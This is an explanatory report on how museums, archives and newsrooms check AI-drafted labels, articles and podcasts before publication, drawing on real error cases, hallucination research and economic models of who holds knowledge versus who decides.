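# Expert verification of AI-generated content in institutions: who checks, who decides, and why they are often different people

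## From AI draft to publication: the steps and the people

Expert verification of AI-generated content means checking whether an AI-drafted text or recording is correct before an institution publishes it. Museums use AI for labels and online object descriptions, archives for catalogue entries and summaries, and newsrooms for articles and audio. Most of these institutions promise that a human reviews the result, but that promise doesn't specify whether the reviewer knows the subject or can stop publication. The person who knows the subject and the person who decides are often different people, if only because nobody can know every subject a large institution publishes on.

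### An invented label

The following example is invented, including the museum, the object and the painters. A museum owns a portrait miniature whose database record gives the maker only as "Harle, Bristol". The digital team wants text for three hundred objects that have never had any, and a language model drafts all of it in an afternoon. For the miniature it produces this:

> Portrait of a naval officer, about 1795. Thomas Harle painted this miniature in watercolour on ivory for the sitter's wife to wear while her husband was at sea. The fine stippling of the face is typical of his Bristol workshop.

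A digital editor tightens the wording and marks the text "ready". The curator of miniatures would have caught the error in the second sentence. Some years ago a conservator opened the frame and found the signature of Thomas's sister Anne, and the curator recorded this in a paper file. But she is on leave, and the head of the department, whose field is ceramics, finds the label clear and plausible and approves it, so the museum publishes it with the wrong painter's name.

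Every AI draft that an institution publishes passes through the same five steps, though people often take some of them without noticing.

1. Commissioning: somebody decides that a text is wanted and that an AI system will draft it. Here the digital team did so, and in choosing three hundred objects it also settled how much checking there would be to do.
2. Assigning a checker: somebody names the person who will examine the draft. In the example nobody did, and the job fell to the editor because the file reached her next.
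3. Checking: the checker compares the draft with what he or she knows or can look up. The editor checked the prose.
4. Reporting the result: the checker tells whoever decides what the check covered and what it turned up. By "ready" the editor meant that the wording was finished. The department head understood that the facts were right.
5. Deciding on release: somebody publishes the text, sends it back or withholds it.

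These steps involve three roles. A subject expert, such as a curator, an archivist or the reporter who covered the story, knows the subject well enough to tell whether a statement about it is right. The checker is assigned to examine the draft before release and may or may not be a subject expert. The decision-maker is the person or body that can publish, withhold or withdraw the material. In the example, the curator, the editor and the department head each held one role, though in a small museum the curator might have held all three.

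Letting one person both judge and approve content carries its own risk, as a case that did not involve AI shows. In 2026 the National Museum of Korea exhibited a piece of calligraphy as the work of an independence activist, Park Won-geun. Seven outside experts later confirmed that Park Jung-yang, a collaborator with Japanese colonial rule, had written it. According to The Korea Times' *Chief of national museum apologizes over wrongful attribution of item on display* (2026), the piece belonged to the museum's director, You Hong-june, who had recommended it for display. The director had majored in calligraphy history, felt confident of the attribution and did not seek authentication. Because the person with the expertise also made the decision, no second person had to ask for evidence.

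### Who did what before generative AI

Large museums had elaborate routines for producing labels long before AI could draft them. Under the British Museum's guidelines (2024; text dated August 2022), a curator usually writes the first draft and an interpretation manager edits it for clarity and house style. Heads of department comment next, then the director and deputies, and the interpretation manager signs off the final proof. Curators keep "ultimate responsibility" for the label's accuracy throughout. The museum had therefore already separated the person who answers for the facts from the person who sends the label to production, but the curator had also written the label and saw it again at the end.

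The V&A's *Writing Labels & Gallery Text* (2013) describes a similar process for the Europe galleries. One curator drafted the labels for a display, another checked them for the whole gallery, and departments such as metalwork and ceramics compared them with their latest research. A concept team signed off. An editor and an educator then worked on the wording, and the text went back to everybody for final comments so that the curators could catch anything the editing had spoiled.

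Routines of this kind did not always settle who made the final decision. *The Path to "Final Copy"* (Huizinga, Hills and Mair, 2016) describes a case at the Nelson-Atkins Museum of Art in Kansas City. An interpretive planner, whose job is to make text work for visitors, found that a label had been installed without her edits. The curator had apparently taken them for suggestions. The museum then rewrote its procedure so that the curator and planner had to agree before a text moved to the next step. If they miss a renegotiated deadline, the label carries only identification. When the paper was written, the museum had used that default once.

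Archives commonly divided the work less. The archivist who sorted a collection also described it, and a senior colleague might look over the description before it entered the catalogue.

*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) found two main patterns in newsrooms, which it calls the magazine model and the newspaper model. At a magazine, a fact-checker who had no part in the story checks it line by line against the reporter's source material and sometimes interviews people again. At a newspaper, the reporter is responsible for the facts, editors challenge whatever looks doubtful, and copy editors may verify names and figures. Of the outlets surveyed, 34% gave the work to designated fact-checkers and 15% to copy editors; the rest relied on some combination of journalists and editors. Most of the fact-checkers (87%) had no science degree. This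 is less of a problem than it sounds, because a fact-checker mainly compares a text with evidence that somebody else has gathered, and the reporter supplies the knowledge of the subject. But the method depends on having that evidence, and an AI draft may come without notes, recordings or any source that a person has read.

### What cheap drafts changed

In nearly all these arrangements, someone had to learn about an object or event to write about it. Even at the Denver Museum of Nature and Science, where professional writers rather than scientists usually draft the labels, Huizinga and colleagues note that the writers first meet with the science staff. This learning was part of why drafting was slow. A language model produces the text without anyone at the institution learning anything, so a subject expert's knowledge may not reach the text until the checking step, and may never reach it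 if the checker lacks that knowledge.

Checking is harder at high volume. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a news site that depends mostly on one person, who writes more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under ten minutes for each story, including any checking. Museums work more slowly, but drafting outpaces review there too. At the British Museum, circulating text to department heads and directors typically takes about four weeks, and a faster first draft does not shorten that.

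Errors in a model's draft are also hard to spot because the wrong sentences are usually as well written as the right ones. A person unsure of the facts often writes a vague sentence or leaves a gap with a question mark. Good presentation can hide a fake in a museum too. In 2005 the artist Banksy stuck a fake cave painting to a wall of the British Museum, with an identification number and a label in the museum's house style. It stayed up for three days, and the museum learned of it from Banksy's website. Museums can't rely on visitors to catch such errors, since by the British Museum's own figures 93% of its visitors have no specialist knowledge.

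### How a language model comes to write a fluent falsehood

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust it on an enormous body of text until its output resembles that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model picks up spelling because its patterns recur constantly, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. Even if a particular birthday appeared once or never in the training text, the model has processed countless sentences of the form "she was born on", so it completes the sentence with one of 365 possible dates, only one of which is right.

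Their proof uses an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that makes many sorting mistakes is giving substantial probability to false statements, and it will generate some of them. The rate of false output is at least twice the rate of sorting mistakes, apart from correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays are an example of facts without a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

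Much of a museum's or archive's knowledge is of this kind. The maker of a minor object may appear in one catalogue or in none. In the invented example, Thomas Harle appears in dozens of sale records and Anne Harle in a paper file, so an AI draft is far more likely to name Thomas.

The second stage, post-training, should teach a model to hold back when it is unsure, and developers do reduce errors there. But the usual tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for wrong answers accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses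 nine points, so the same guess loses eight points on average. People who rate answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training rewards sounding certain even when the certainty is unfounded.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model was not searching the web, and models have become much stronger since. Searching helps when someone has published the fact, but it cannot confirm a signature recorded only in a paper file. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) also warn, in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, that retrieved documents may make a conclusion seem authoritative when the cited passages do not support it.

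Researchers disagree about whether such errors are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know". That is true, but a museum that asked such a system for three hundred labels would mostly get "I don't know". Researchers have also found that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but an ordinary draft label doesn't show the editor how likely it is to be correct.

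### Three ways an error gets published

A false statement can reach the public because nobody competent checked it, because someone competent checked it and missed the error, or because someone found the error but could not stop publication.

The invented label was published because nobody competent checked it. The same happened with a summer supplement that the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried in May 2025, which included a reading list full of books that do not exist. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for the list and, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), had not checked it. King Features, which sold the papers the supplement, told Fortune (2025) that Buscaglia had not disclosed using AI, which its policy forbids. The Sun-Times' owner told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section because they assumed the supplier had an editorial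 process. Checking the list required no rare expertise, since a bookseller would have quickly spotted the problem. Outlets also trusted bought-in copy before AI. About half of those in the survey by Borel and colleagues did not fact-check material they had aggregated from elsewhere.

Including a subject expert in the process does not guarantee that anyone competent checks the AI's output. In April 2026 a reporter at the Liberty Times, a large Taiwanese daily, was covering two campaign events at once. She gave an AI tool the audio and asked only for a transcript, then filed a story about a confrontation between two politicians that had never happened. She had the recording but did not play it back. Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI* adds that the story was apparently published without proper editorial oversight.

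Cases in which a competent person looked and missed the error are harder to document. In late 2025 Business Insider began publishing AI-written stories, which human editors oversee, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Semafor's *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reports that one of the first dozen or so included a minor correction. Presumably an editor read that story and missed the mistake, though the editor may not have been an expert on its subject. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) collects many incidents, including one in which The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Outsiders can seldom tell whether someone compared such a quotation with a recording and missed the error, or whether nobody checked, as with the Sun-Times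 list.

The Washington Post is the clearest case of people finding errors but being unable to stop publication. In three rounds of testing before the Post released AI-generated personal podcasts in December 2025, testers judged between 68% and 84% of the scripts unfit to publish. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, reports that the product review team still recommended release, with a notice that the tool was a work in progress. The testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so the percentages probably overstate how many were seriously wrong. But the Post had the finding in writing before the launch, and a more knowledgeable tester would have made no difference. The planner's missing edits at the Nelson-Atkins were a mild, pre-AI example of the same problem.

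These failures need very different remedies. If nobody competent checks the drafts, the institution needs to get them to a subject expert. If its experts miss errors, it needs to give them better conditions for checking. If its experts are ignored, it needs to change who decides, or what the decision-maker must do in response to a finding. Yet the log can show the same entry in all three cases, that a human reviewed the text. Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. They point out that when a high share of drafts is approved unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality, and the approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

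## Why organisations separate knowledge from the right to decide

In the invented museum, the curator knew who had painted the miniature, but the department head decided whether to publish the label. The museum could have made sure the department head learned what the curator knew, or let the curator decide. Organisations often do neither, and the main explanations for this come from economists and management scholars, most of whom were writing decades before anyone used AI to draft a label.

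### The cost of moving knowledge and the cost of moving the decision

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) start from the limited capacity of a single mind. They call knowledge "general" if it is easy to pass on, like a price or a quantity, and "specific" if it is hard to pass on, like the quirks of one machine. Knowledge has been passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying someone a physics book does not count. By this definition, most of what a curator knows about a collection is specific.

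Jensen and Meckling argue that even when a decision depends on a single fact, what matters is the cost of transferring the whole body of knowledge that contains it, though afterwards it always seems that a short message would have been enough. The curator could have told the department head in ten seconds that Anne Harle signed the miniature. But before the draft existed, nobody knew that this fact, out of thousands in the curator's files, would matter. To be sure of passing it on, the curator would have had to pass on the rest too, most of which the department head would never use.

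Moving the decision to the expert has a different cost, because experts have their own aims. Jensen and Meckling plot both costs against how far down the hierarchy the decision sits. The cost of poor information falls as the decision moves from the chief executive towards the expert. The cost of conflicting aims starts at zero and rises at an increasing rate. The best level is where moving the decision further down would raise the second cost by as much as it lowered the first. If the expert works below the top, that level is somewhat above the expert's own, because at the expert's level the first cost has stopped falling while the second is still rising. Even an organisation that strikes the best balance will therefore have people deciding things that someone below them understands better.

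In a market, a dealer who recognises an underpriced miniature can buy it and so gain the right to decide what happens to it. Management has to grant a curator the right to publish a label, because the curator has no way to buy it.

Organisations also split decisions, giving one person the right to initiate and carry out a proposal and another the right to ratify it and monitor the results. Under the older routines for writing labels, the curator usually initiated the text and others ratified it. In the invented museum, the digital team initiated the text and the department head ratified it. This left the curator with neither right, although nobody had decided to take hers away.

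Better information technology can shift decisions to headquarters or to local managers. Jensen and Meckling mention Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters used detailed data from its shops to send them instructions hour by hour. At the department store chain J.C. Penney, central buyers showed goods to store managers over closed-circuit television, and the managers chose what would sell locally. An AI tool could bring collection records to a director or visitor research to a curator, but only if somebody has recorded the information. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations typically give an AI system the written procedure, while experienced staff also use all the exceptions they remember. They cite a hospital study in which several AI tools with strong test accuracy disappointed until managers faced the gap between what the experts had recorded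 and what they knew how to do.

### Problems that nobody passes up

Most organisations don't assign an expert to every task. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows why this can be efficient. Ordinary workers learn to solve the common, easy problems, and specialists take the rarer and harder ones. Specialists then spend their time on the cases that need them, and nobody has to identify those cases in advance.

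The arrangement depends on workers noticing when they don't know enough to decide. The digital editor would have had to ask somebody if she had been given an empty label and a record reading "Harle, Bristol", but three well-written sentences gave her no reason to ask. *Controlling Context* (2025), a paper on generative AI in high-precision work, gives the example that a model might write that William I of the Netherlands became king of Holland in 1806, that he did so in 1807, or that Louis Bonaparte did so in 1806. Only the last is true, but all three are plausible to anyone who doesn't know the period.

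*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds AI to a hierarchy of this kind. In the model, workers solve the easiest problems themselves, AI guides them through harder ones, and human experts handle the hardest. To catch AI errors, an expert reviews every task done with AI guidance and spends more time with the worker when there is an error to correct. This fixes a weakness of the older arrangement, in which review depended on the worker having doubts, but it takes a good deal of expert time. The paper also finds that when AI takes over answering workers' questions, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers to save on wages. If a museum hires this way but skips the expert review, it has fewer people who might notice an error by chance.

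A rule for sending work to a specialist can help only if the person using it can tell when it applies. Li and Zhao object to instructions such as "complex cases go to a human" because an outsider fails to see the complexity. They prefer rules that name the missing information. For the miniature, a rule sending any record with a surname but no forename to the curator would have worked, and an editor who knew nothing about miniatures could have followed it.

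### Tools bought as technology

Henry Mintzberg's *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979) describes what he called the professional bureaucracy, a type of organisation typical of hospitals and universities. Trained specialists do the central work and control most of how they do it, because outsiders cannot write detailed rules for it or easily supervise it. Managers control budgets, buildings and support services, and deal with funders. Some archives and many museums with curatorial departments look much like this.

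The division works well enough when a matter clearly belongs to one side. Curators decide how to describe a miniature, and managers decide which boiler to buy. An AI drafting tool looks like a purchase for managers to decide. A digital or IT department compares suppliers on price and security, and the argument for buying is the staff time it will save. But the tool also produces statements about objects, which used to be the curators' job. Mintzberg was not writing about AI, but his account suggests how curators could lose control of descriptions without having had a chance to object, because they may first hear of the tool when the drafts are already arriving. A newsroom that classes an AI feature as a product could bypass its reporters in the same way.

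### Formal and real authority

Even when a rule makes clear who decides, someone else may control the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. A superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but does better to approve it if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

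Their model has a decision-maker and an expert, who choose among at least three options that look alike at first. For the miniature, these might be a label naming Thomas Harle, one naming Anne and one naming nobody. At least one option is bad enough that neither person would choose blindly. Both can investigate, and an investigation reveals either everything about the options or nothing. The decision-maker's investigation succeeds with probability E and the expert's with probability e.

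The decision-maker gains B from the best choice. In the simplest version, the expert's preferred option is also the decision-maker's with probability α, and otherwise brings the decision-maker nothing. If the decision-maker knows which option is best, the gain is B. If only the expert knows, the decision-maker approves the expert's proposal and gains α·B on average. If neither knows, nothing happens and the gain is zero. Before subtracting the cost of the decision-maker's own effort, the expected gain is

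E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The value of e depends on E because experts decide how hard to investigate. Suppose the expert gets a private benefit b, such as professional standing, from seeing the preferred option carried out. The expert's investigation matters only when the decision-maker doesn't already know the answer, so its expected benefit to the expert is (1 − E)·e·b. Aghion and Tirole do not specify a formula for the cost of effort. If it is b·e²/2, each further step towards certainty costs more than the last, and the expert keeps going until the extra benefit, (1 − E)·b, equals the extra cost, b·e. Cancelling b gives e = 1 − E.

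Now let B be 100 and α be 0.9, and compare a decision-maker who rarely knows the answer with one who often does.

| | E = 0.2 | E = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability of finding out (e) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Decision-maker knows | 20% of cases | 60% of cases |
| Only the expert knows | 64% | 16% |
| Neither knows | 16% | 24% |
| Decision-maker's gain | 20 + 57.6 = 77.6 | 60 + 14.4 = 74.4 |

The second decision-maker knows the answer three times as often as the first but ends up worse off, because the expert now investigates so much less that cases in which neither of them knows are more common. If the expert had kept investigating as before, the gain would have risen to 88.8.

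This result depends on the assumptions. With these numbers, the gain is lowest when E is about 0.44 and rises back above 77.6 once E passes about 0.69, so a decision-maker who becomes very well informed still benefits. At E = 0.6, the decision-maker loses only if e drops below about 0.49, and a curator who investigates out of professional pride may not cut back that much. The loss is a risk for organisations whose experts make valuable proposals. If α were 0.5, the same change in E would raise the gain from 52 to 68, because the expert's proposals would be worth less to begin with.

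The model also doesn't describe ordinary supervision. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with cases in which everybody knows beforehand what a wrong action would be, such as cheating on taxes, and closer inspection makes people behave better. Checking whether an archivist has filled in a form is one such case. But nobody knows beforehand who painted a miniature, and an archivist or curator who expects others to settle such questions has less reason to look into them.

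Giving the expert formal authority can restore the incentive to investigate. The expert then investigates up to e = 1 − β·E, where β is the share of b that the expert can expect from the decision-maker's preferred option. If β is 0.5 and E stays the same, the decision-maker's gain becomes 83 at E = 0.2 and 81 at E = 0.6, both better than before. If β is 0.9, the gains are 77.4 and 73.8, slightly worse than keeping the decision. Delegation helps most when the expert stands to lose from being overruled. These figures leave out that, in the full model, the decision-maker would also investigate less after handing over the decision.

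Formal authority also affects what experts tell their superiors. Suppose the curator has a paper file of background information that would make it easier for the department head to investigate. Sharing it raises E, and therefore the risk that the department head overrules her. In the model, she gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.8 and β at 0.5, she would rather keep the file to herself. An expert who makes the decision has no such reason to withhold information, but may still not share it if explaining takes effort.

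Overload and urgency shift real authority downwards. A superior with too many decisions, or too little time to consider them, learns less about each one and approves more proposals. This can be sensible when the people making the proposals have investigated the matter. Aghion and Tirole assume that someone who has found out nothing will admit it and propose nothing. AI drafting breaks this assumption, because a proposal arrives whether or not anybody has investigated. The department head with three hundred labels to approve behaved much as their model predicts, and handed real authority to a team that knew no more about the miniature than the department head did.

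### A decision-maker with an AI tool

Aghion and Tirole wrote long before language models, so applying their work to AI is an inference. The most direct inference treats an AI research assistant as something that raises E. A department head who can query a collection database in plain English will know the answer more often without asking the curator. If the curator notices and stops checking things nobody asks about, the museum could move from the left column of the table to the right.

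Giving the same tool to the curator would have a different effect, since it would make investigation easier for the person who already does most of it. At E = 0.2, raising e from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 7.2 points to the decision-maker's gain. Institutions tend to discuss whether to buy such a tool, and on this account they should also discuss who should get it.

All this assumes that the tool informs the decision-maker. It might only make the decision-maker feel informed, a case the original model doesn't cover. Suppose the decision-maker knows the answer in 20% of cases but, with fluent answers on the screen, feels sure in 60%. The expert expects to be ignored in that 60% and investigates accordingly, with e at 0.4. The cases of real knowledge bring 20 points, and the cases in which the decision-maker still asks the expert bring 14.4. In the remaining 40% of cases, the decision-maker acts on false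 confidence. If those choices are worth half as much as the best ones on average, they add 20 points, for a total of 54.4. If they are worth nothing, the total is 34.4. Even if they all happened to be right, the total would only reach 74.4, the same as for a decision-maker who really knew the answer in 60% of cases.

The outcome could also be worse than any of these figures. Some options in the model do real harm, and a superior who is aware of his or her own ignorance avoids them by asking the expert or doing nothing. A tool that leaves the superior ignorant but no longer aware of it takes away that protection. For a newspaper, libel or a false accusation does far more damage than an empty space on the page.

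### The case for separation

Subject experts are still not necessarily the right people to decide what gets published. A curator who would be embarrassed by a wrong label but hardly affected by a missing one will want more checking than the museum as a whole should pay for. Leaving three hundred objects without any text is also a failure, though nobody complains about it. Somebody has to weigh the risk of wrong labels against the harm of missing ones, and a specialist in miniatures has no special knowledge of what else the museum could do with the money.

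Experts can also misjudge readers. A label that satisfies a curator's colleagues may still lose most visitors by the second line. Some experts resist interference in their field, or treat a colleague's expertise as optional, as the curator at the Nelson-Atkins apparently did with the planner's edits. An expert who decides alone, like the director of the National Museum of Korea, does not have to convince anyone else.

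Scale is another reason for the separation. An exhibition or a newspaper draws on many fields, and giving each specialist the last word on everything that touches their field could stop the exhibition from opening or the newspaper from going to print. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms have usually centralised decisions that affect their overall image, such as advertising, because one division's preferred choice can hurt the others. A false label damages a museum's image, but so does a dull or endlessly delayed exhibition.

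These are good reasons for someone other than the curator to decide whether a text is worth having, how long it should be and when it is due, but much weaker reasons for that person to decide who painted the miniature. In practice, a single approval usually covers both kinds of decision, so a department head who is entitled to say that the work is taking too long can also dismiss a doubt about the facts.

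### Why warnings get discounted

An expert who is more or less cautious than the decision-maker is also harder to believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed adviser and a decision-maker who have different preferences. In equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other, the adviser's report shows only which of several broad categories the truth falls into. Reports can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

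In an invented example, doubts about a text range in seriousness from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The decision-maker wants the amount of extra checking to equal the seriousness of the doubt, while the curator always wants 0.1 more. Each person's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual amount of checking and the amount they want. If the decision-maker believed the curator's figures, the curator would do best to add 0.1 to each. The decision-maker would expect this and subtract 0.1, the curator would then add more, and exact figures would soon convey nothing about how serious the doubts were.

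Two words can still be credible. The curator says "fine" when the seriousness is below 0.3 and "doubtful" when it is above. The decision-maker responds to each word with the average for its range, 0.15 for "fine" and 0.65 for "doubtful". At exactly 0.3 the curator wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so there is no reason to misreport. But a curator who is certain that a label is wrong, at seriousness 1, can also say only "doubtful" and gets 0.65, so the most serious warnings are discounted the most. If the curator wanted at least 0.25 more checking than the decision-maker, words would carry no information.

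The Washington Post told its podcast testers to fail a script when in doubt. That would have given managers a reason to discount the failures, though they may not have reasoned that way.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a decision-maker does better to let the expert decide than to take the expert's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, delegation always leads to 0.1 too much checking, an average loss of 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Listening to "fine" and "doubtful" loses about 0.031 on average, three times as much, because each word covers so many different cases. Once the difference in caution exceeds about 0.29, the decision-maker does better to ignore the expert and decide alone. On this reasoning, a museum that has a mildly overcautious curator and knows very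 little about miniatures should let the curator decide and accept the extra checking.

Many managers prefer to keep a veto when they delegate. Dessein finds that the veto typically makes the manager worse off unless the conflict of interest with the expert is extreme. One explanation is that an expert who expects a veto will propose what is likely to pass, so the manager learns less of what the expert knows.

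These conclusions apply less strongly to publishing, for two reasons. The first theory concerns claims that the listener cannot check, but a curator can often provide evidence. A photograph of Anne Harle's signature settles the question however cautious the curator is known to be, while the listener will discount "I have a feeling this isn't Thomas". The second reason is that a curator and a museum usually want the same thing. Their interests differ only in certain cases, which the curator may recognise and the department head may not. When the size of the conflict depends on what the expert knows, delegation no longer has a general advantage in theory.

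Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested a situation of this kind in the laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both players preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite earned the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favourite reversed those payoffs, and a compromise gave them 80 each. The manager could take the worker's advice or hand over the choice, with or without ruling out some projects. Workers distorted the truth mainly when interests clashed and almost always told it otherwise, and their advice was more informative than standard predictions implied. When managers delegated, they ruled out more projects as conflict became more likely, but they often kept the decision and relied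 on advice.

That is mildly encouraging for institutions that want to keep a curator as adviser, although sending a message in a laboratory is free, while a curator whose warning delays an exhibition can lose some goodwill. The result doesn't explain why managers so often keep decisions to themselves. In an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim, which Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof discuss, many participants refused to delegate even when delegating would have earned them more. One explanation is that they expected honest advice, and another is that people like being in charge. In *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, Dessein and Holden (2021) find that if making decisions is a benefit in itself, superiors who know little about a matter may fail to delegate it, and an organisation can do better by removing a layer of management.

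## What makes a check find errors, and what it costs

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an expert who investigates learns either everything or nothing. But a curator checking three hundred draft labels finds only some of the errors, and the department head may then correct only some of those the curator reports.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an institution has N draft texts and a share p of them are wrong, with one error in each faulty text. Checkers examine a share s of the texts. The detection rate, d, is the share of the errors in those texts that the checkers find. The action rate, a, is the share of the found errors that somebody corrects or withholds before release. The residual errors, meaning those still present at publication, then number

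N·p·(1 − s·d·a).

Take 1,000 texts of which 10% are wrong, so that there are 100 errors to find. The rates in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | s | d | a | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert checks everything and the institution acts on most findings | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28 |
| A generalist checks everything and the institution acts on most findings | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 64 |
| An expert checks everything and the institution overrules half the findings | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 |
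| An expert has time for only half the texts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64 |

A museum that has an expert check its drafts but overrules half her findings publishes almost as many errors as one that uses a generalist and acts on the findings. Because the rates multiply, raising the lowest one usually removes the most errors. At the first museum, raising the action rate from 0.5 to 0.6 removes eight more errors, while raising the expert's detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9 removes only five more.

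Feedback inside an institution responds only to the errors its checkers detect, as Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output. An institution therefore cannot work out the error rate p or the detection rate d from its own records. If checkers report 40 errors in 1,000 texts, there may have been 50 errors and a detection rate of 0.8, which leaves 10 undiscovered, or 100 errors and a detection rate of 0.4, which leaves 60.

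Outsiders can count the errors that remain in published texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a manual check of 100 published articles that the researchers had classed as AI-generated and 100 that they had classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second, typically an invented quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event. These errors remained after any checks the newspapers ran, but the count can't show whether anyone checked the articles before publication.

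### What a check costs the person who wrote the story

Some of the most concrete figures on how long checks take come from Norway. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three news organisations how much time their human checks take. None had measured it, so the times are estimates. Trattner directs a research centre that two of the three, Schibsted Media and the regional daily Bergens Tidende, help to fund, and is preparing a grant application with the third, a small local paper called Fjell-Ljom.

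Reporters at Bergens Tidende write their own stories, and an AI model then writes a short version of each. The newspaper's development editor estimates that writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Checking the model's version takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and an editor then spends another minute or two on it. If the editor would have checked a handwritten version anyway, the newsroom saves between one and almost five minutes per story, or about 15 to 100 minutes a day across 15 to 20 stories. If the editor's check is an extra step, the two checks together can take longer than writing the short version by hand.

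The same editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter thinks is the main point, and "almost never" because of hallucinations. A colleague at Schibsted Media, which owns the paper, told Trattner that hallucinations are surprisingly common, but she was talking about AI-generated content in general, while the editor meant summaries of a text that the checker has just written. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a checker who knows the material may spot them faster, but says he cannot separate the two explanations.

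Office workers report a very different experience. Trattner cites a Workday survey of 3,200 employees at large companies, in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. In another survey, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 American employees said that each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. These are people's own estimates and concern longer documents, so nobody should set two hours against two minutes. But the recipient of a colleague's AI-written report often has to work out what a right answer would look like before judging whether this is one. The reporter in Bergen already knows. (Knowing is no use to a reporter who doesn't look, as the Liberty Times story showed.)

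*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) quantifies this advantage with a model in which a checker searches a draft that may contain an error. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A published error takes c minutes to put right, and one caught before publication takes R minutes, so catching it early saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains, multiplied by (c − R)/κ, is greater than one. A sensible checker therefore stops when that chance has fallen to κ/(c − R).

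In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, the generalist checker should spend about 12 minutes on each and will leave errors in 0.85% of them. If a curator who knows the collection needs one minute to find an error instead of five, she should spend about 4 minutes on each draft and will leave errors in 0.17%. The museum would then publish a fifth as many errors for a third of the checking time, so it would pay about the same even if the curator's time cost three times as much per minute as the generalist's. But curators' time is scarce, and the model assumes that she has four minutes for each draft.

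### What qualified reviewers miss

The table's detection rate of 0.8 was generous. The clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in AI drafts and counted how many the reviewers removed. Curators and editors work under different conditions, and their rates may be higher or lower.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors failed to fix two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to epocrates' digest of the study. Afterwards 90% of the doctors agreed that the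 drafts were trustworthy.

The researchers counted edits, so a doctor who noticed an error but left it unchanged counts as having missed it. The result therefore measures d and a together. At a combined rate of one third, 67 of the 100 errors in the earlier example would reach the public. These reviewers were qualified in the subject and had the authority to change the text, so it is not obvious that better qualifications or more authority would fix the problem.

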